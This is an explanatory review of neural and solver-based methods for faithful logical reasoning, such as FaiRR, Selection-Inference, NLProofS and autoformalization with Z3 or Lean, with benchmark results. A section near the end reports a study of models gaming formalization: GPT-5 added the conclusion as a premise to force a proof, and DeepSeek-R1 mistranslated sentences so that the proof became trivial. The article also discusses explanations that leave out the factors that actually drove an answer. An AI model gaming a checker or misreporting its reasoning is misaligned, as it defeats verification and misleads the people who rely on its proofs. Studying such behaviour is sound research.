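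Such errors can also lead to further errors. In another case, the false sentence "Dave is quiet" was added to the theory, and ProofWriter combined it with the rule that quiet people are cold and concluded that Dave is not a cat. Sanyal and colleagues had not used the name Dave in these theories, so ProofWriter probably learned the name from the original training data.

In FaiRR, an added sentence can change which rule and facts the selectors pick. Once they have picked, it can't affect the conclusion.

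### New names, new attributes and early stopping

Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR on open-world problems up to depth 3 and compared it with an iterative ProofWriter. They then replaced words in the test problems with words absent from the training data. One version changed only the names of people, animals and other subjects, another changed only the attributes, and a third changed both. All figures are percentages.

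| Test problems | ProofWriter answers | FaiRR answers | ProofWriter proofs | FaiRR proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| New names | 89.6 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 95.9 |
| New attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| New names and attributes | 94.8 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 94.3 |

FaiRR's advantage over ProofWriter with new names grew with depth. At depth 3, FaiRR answered 89.8% of the questions correctly and ProofWriter answered 72.7%. With new attributes, FaiRR did slightly worse than ProofWriter.

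Sanyal and colleagues conclude that FaiRR relies less on spurious cues from the names. But ProofWriter did better when both names and attributes were new than when only the names were, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps new names combined with familiar attributes were especially hard for ProofWriter to handle.

When a system has separate parts, researchers can find and retrain the weak one. Training only the composer on the new names raised FaiRR's accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%, while retraining only the fact selector made no difference.

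FaiRR's main weakness is stopping too soon. In a sample of 50 errors, 80% occurred because the rule selector stopped the system before it had derived everything it needed. The other 20% were wrong conclusions from the selected sentences. For ProofWriter, early stopping caused 50% of the sampled errors. Because FaiRR's selectors receive the query, nearly all its conclusions are relevant, and it runs about 3.5 times as fast as ProofWriter, which derives everything it can. However, FaiRR misses about 5% of the necessary conclusions in deeper proofs.

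Early stopping also limits transfer to deeper problems. The next table gives results, in percent, at depth 5 for models trained only on questions up to depth 3.

| System | Answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all at once | 98.9 | 24.4 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 96.5 | 82.3 |
| FaiRR | 79.2 | 68.1 |

FaiRR has the lowest answer accuracy of the three but the strongest claim to faithfulness. Even so, 11% of its answers were correct but had proofs that didn't match the gold proof. The composer received the sentences listed in those proofs, so the proofs accurately record its input. Some may contain a faulty step that happened to produce a true conclusion, and others may be valid proofs that the exact-match scoring rejected.

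### Selection-Inference: the same restriction without training

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2023), in *Selection-Inference*, applied a similar restriction to a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model five worked examples for selecting sentences and five for drawing conclusions, with no further training.

In the selection step, the model scores every sentence in the problem, and the program takes the most probable one. The program repeats this until it has enough sentences for one inference. In an earlier version, the model wrote out its selection freely and often made up facts. In the inference step, the model receives only the selected sentences, without the question, and writes a new one. The program adds the new sentence to the problem, repeats both steps a fixed number of times, and takes the last inference as the answer.

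The tests covered ten tasks, five from ProofWriter and five from bAbI, a set of simple generated stories. The table gives average accuracy in percent when the model had to write the answer itself.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94 | 33.84 |
| Written reasoning | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | not tested |

The gain over direct answering is less impressive than it looks, because answers had to match the expected text exactly. When the small model chose from a list of possible answers instead, it scored 59.21% with no reasoning at all. Creswell and colleagues describe this score as significantly worse than Selection-Inference's, but it is slightly higher. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because multiple choice is an easier test. Selection-Inference's 17-point lead over written reasoning is better evidence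 for the method, since both had to write the answer.

A system that must compute its answer from the written steps can still get many of those steps wrong. When people checked such a system's traces on the bAbI tasks, they judged 60% of the selections valid and 56% of the inferences correct, compared with 47% and 38% for ordinary written reasoning.

Choosing the premises is harder than using them. When Creswell and colleagues trained the model on ProofWriter, the inference part reached over 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection part was still less accurate after 40,000 steps, especially on problems that needed many inferences. The trained system answered 78.95% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, up from 57.93% with prompts alone.

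Unlike FaiRR, Selection-Inference doesn't stop too early, because it doesn't decide when to stop. It also assumes every question has a definite answer, so it can't conclude that a statement is unknown.

### NLProofS: a prover that knows the goal and a verifier that does not

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, point out that a model that can't see the query tends to write valid but irrelevant steps, while one that can see it tends to invent steps that lead to it. In one of their examples, the query is "The next new moon will occur on June 30", and the premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. An earlier system, EntailmentWriter, concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, a date that appears nowhere in the premises.

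Their system, NLProofS, instead divides the work between two networks, a prover and a verifier. The prover receives the goal and proposes several possible next steps. The verifier receives only the premises and conclusion of one step and scores its validity from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on correct steps and on faulty ones that a program made by removing a premise, swapping in an irrelevant one or negating the conclusion.

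The score of a step is the average of the verifier's score and the probability that the prover gave the step. Given facts have a score of 1, and a conclusion's score is

min(score of the step, scores of its premises).

NLProofS scores a proof by its lowest-scoring step. If the steps to "Bob is rough" and "Bob is green" scored 0.9 and 0.6, the proof would score 0.6. A proof whose two steps each scored 0.8 would rank higher. NLProofS starts with one quick proof and keeps trying to extend partial proofs until no new step improves any score.

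The main test was EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 expert-written proofs about school science. With irrelevant sentences included, NLProofS reproduced the whole expert proof 33.3% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier system. The search and the verifier contributed little to this. The prover alone scored 31.8%, and repeated runs of each version varied by about as much as the 1.5-point difference between them.

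Exact match may understate the benefit, so Yang and colleagues also judged 100 steps from each system by hand. They found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for the prover alone and 77% for the full system. With samples this small, the 12-point difference between the prover alone and the full system could be due to chance.

The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker problems, where many statements have no proof. NLProofS tries to prove both the query and its negation, and a small classifier chooses the label from the two proof scores. Removing the verifier's scores lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 67.0%. The prover was trained only on provable statements, so it also gave high scores to proofs of false ones.

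NLProofS computes its answer from the scores of the written proof steps, so the proof has some influence on the answer by design. But the verifier checks only whether a step is valid, not why the prover proposed it. The prover can generate a conclusion because the goal requires it and find premises afterwards, and the step will still pass if those premises support the conclusion.

### Translating the problem for a solver

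Other systems use the language model only to translate. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, defines autoformalization as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of a sentence. A solver then does the deduction. For "Bob is green", the model would write:

- Big(bob)
- ∀x (Big(x) → Rough(x))
- ∀x (Rough(x) → Green(x))
- query: Green(bob)

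The solver adds ¬Green(bob) to the premises and searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true. None exists, so the query is true. If the solver had found one, it would have replaced ¬Green(bob) with Green(bob) and searched again. The answer would then be "false" if the second search found no such situation, and "unknown" if it found one.

This method has several versions. Logic-LM uses different solvers for different kinds of problem. LINC has the model translate the problem several times and takes a majority vote, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* cites a comparison of three solvers by Lam and colleagues, in which the share of translations that ran varied substantially between solvers and was closely tied to final accuracy.

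*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) compared two systems on FOLIO's 203 validation problems, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash without worked examples. One reasoned step by step in English. The other wrote a program for the solver Z3 and had up to three attempts to repair it if it didn't run.

| Correct label | Problems | Written reasoning: correct | Solver: correct |
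|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 65 (89.0%) | 66 (90.4%) |
| False | 61 | 27 (44.3%) | 47 (77.0%) |
| Uncertain | 69 | 58 (84.1%) | 63 (91.3%) |
| All | 203 | 150 (73.89%) | 176 (86.70%) |

Twenty of the solver's 26 extra correct answers were on false statements. Several models in the QMFOL tests labelled false statements "unknown", whereas a solver always tests both possibilities. This may explain the difference, but Ni and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the written reasoning produced.

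They had cleaned the dataset by checking its formulas with a theorem prover and having language models repair mismatches, but 39 of the 203 problems (19.2%) remained flagged for manual review. They found possible label errors in only 1.5% of the problems, far fewer than Brunello and colleagues found by hand. The solver's lead is probably too large for these errors to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also well behind current models, which may need a solver less.

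A solver can make results much worse when a problem relies on unstated knowledge. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o with and without a solver. On logic puzzles with many possible arrangements, its average accuracy was 28.2% with written reasoning and 71.7% when it wrote a Python program for a solver. On EntailmentBank, it scored 81.8% with written reasoning and 27.4% with the logic language Prolog. Its Prolog translations left out facts that a reader would take for granted, so the solver couldn't complete the proofs. The prompt may explain part of this gap, because it included no worked example for the EntailmentBank translations, and on the puzzles an example doubled GPT-4o's accuracy with Prolog.

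A solver's strictness can also lower its score even when its answers are correct. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that, on legal problems, solvers often answered "neutral" where language models answered that a conclusion followed. The models had added assumptions that were not in the text.

### Valid proofs from wrong translations

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that don't run, which produce an error message, from translations that run but have the wrong meaning, which can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim.

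In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models mistranslate problems to get a proof accepted in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 the 203 FOLIO problems and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. In some runs, they told the models which answer to prove, and sometimes that answer was wrong. The models mostly reported failure instead of changing the translation to make the answer provable, so Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved in one pass.

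A language model judged that 95 of 124 wrong answers in these runs came from faithful translations. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer, so in each case either the dataset's label was wrong or ambiguous, or the judge missed a mistranslation. The judge missed at least one, in which a conclusion about "a design by Max" became a statement about a design that Max adores.

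Kim and colleagues then separated the two tasks into stages. The model first translated the problem, then had to prove the result without changing the translation. Accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85.3% to 69.9% for GPT-5 and from 86.6% to 76.4% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 added a premise in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the premise was the conclusion itself. A program can detect added premises by comparing the two stages.

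DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage, but it made errors in the first. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated both sentences correctly but couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as a premise, although it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences as the same formula and noted in its trace that this would make the proof trivial. It answered "true", which matched the label, and comparing the stages did not reveal the error.

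One way to catch such errors is to check each translation against an independent analysis of the sentence. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to list each sentence's possible readings, and Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If any sentence in a problem has no match, the system gives no answer. The table compares the percentages for this method with those for using the first translation that runs. Both methods used translations from three small models.

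| Dataset | First that runs: correct, of all problems | First that runs: correct, of those answered | Checked: correct, of all problems | Checked: correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5 | 85.2 | 25.5 | 100 |
| RuleTaker | 85.3 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 100 |

The checked system made no errors, but it left almost three quarters of the ProofWriter problems unanswered. These datasets also have very regular sentences, and Clark and Katz had to set up naming and interpretation rules for each one. Results on human-written problems such as FOLIO could be much lower.

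A match also shows only that the grammar allows a reading, and the writer may have intended another. "Some dog chases every cat" can mean that a single dog chases all the cats, or that each cat is chased by some dog, possibly a different dog for each. On a harder test set, the system accepted five translations with the second kind of reading when the first kind was intended.

### Why the system chose a rule or stopped

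In FaiRR, the composer is guaranteed to draw its conclusion without using any sentences in the theory except the selected ones. It may still ignore a selected fact or draw on what it learned in training. A solver gives a stronger guarantee for the step from formulas to answer, because it applies exact rules.

Neither guarantee covers the earlier choice of program or rule. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, point out that a model's choice of program can depend on something its explanation never mentions. FaiRR's rule selector has the same weakness because it receives the query and the whole theory.

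This makes FaiRR's "true" answers more trustworthy than its "unknown" ones. It can answer "true" only after the composer has written the query as a conclusion, but it answers "unknown" whenever the rule selector stops before that. If short theories in the training data rarely supported a proof, the selector could learn to stop immediately on them. The system would then answer "unknown" with no written step to explain why, and the record would look the same as if a careful search had found nothing.

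Luo and colleagues propose a method that first asks a model for an answer and an explanation. A second model then deletes everything in the question that the explanation didn't use, and the first model answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier response. A hint that the explanation left out can no longer affect the final answer.

They tested this on general questions with hints, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. For each piece of information, they measured how much it affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. The correlation between these two measures rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method depends on the second model correctly identifying the unused information and on the new explanation crediting the same information as the old one.

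The method could fail on closed-world rule problems, which Luo and colleagues did not test. In the earlier example of negation as failure, Bob is kind because he is young, so "Bob is quiet" is false. A model that overlooked his age might write "Bob is big and not kind, so he is quiet". The method would then delete the unused fact that Bob is young, which would make "Bob is quiet" true in the shortened problem.
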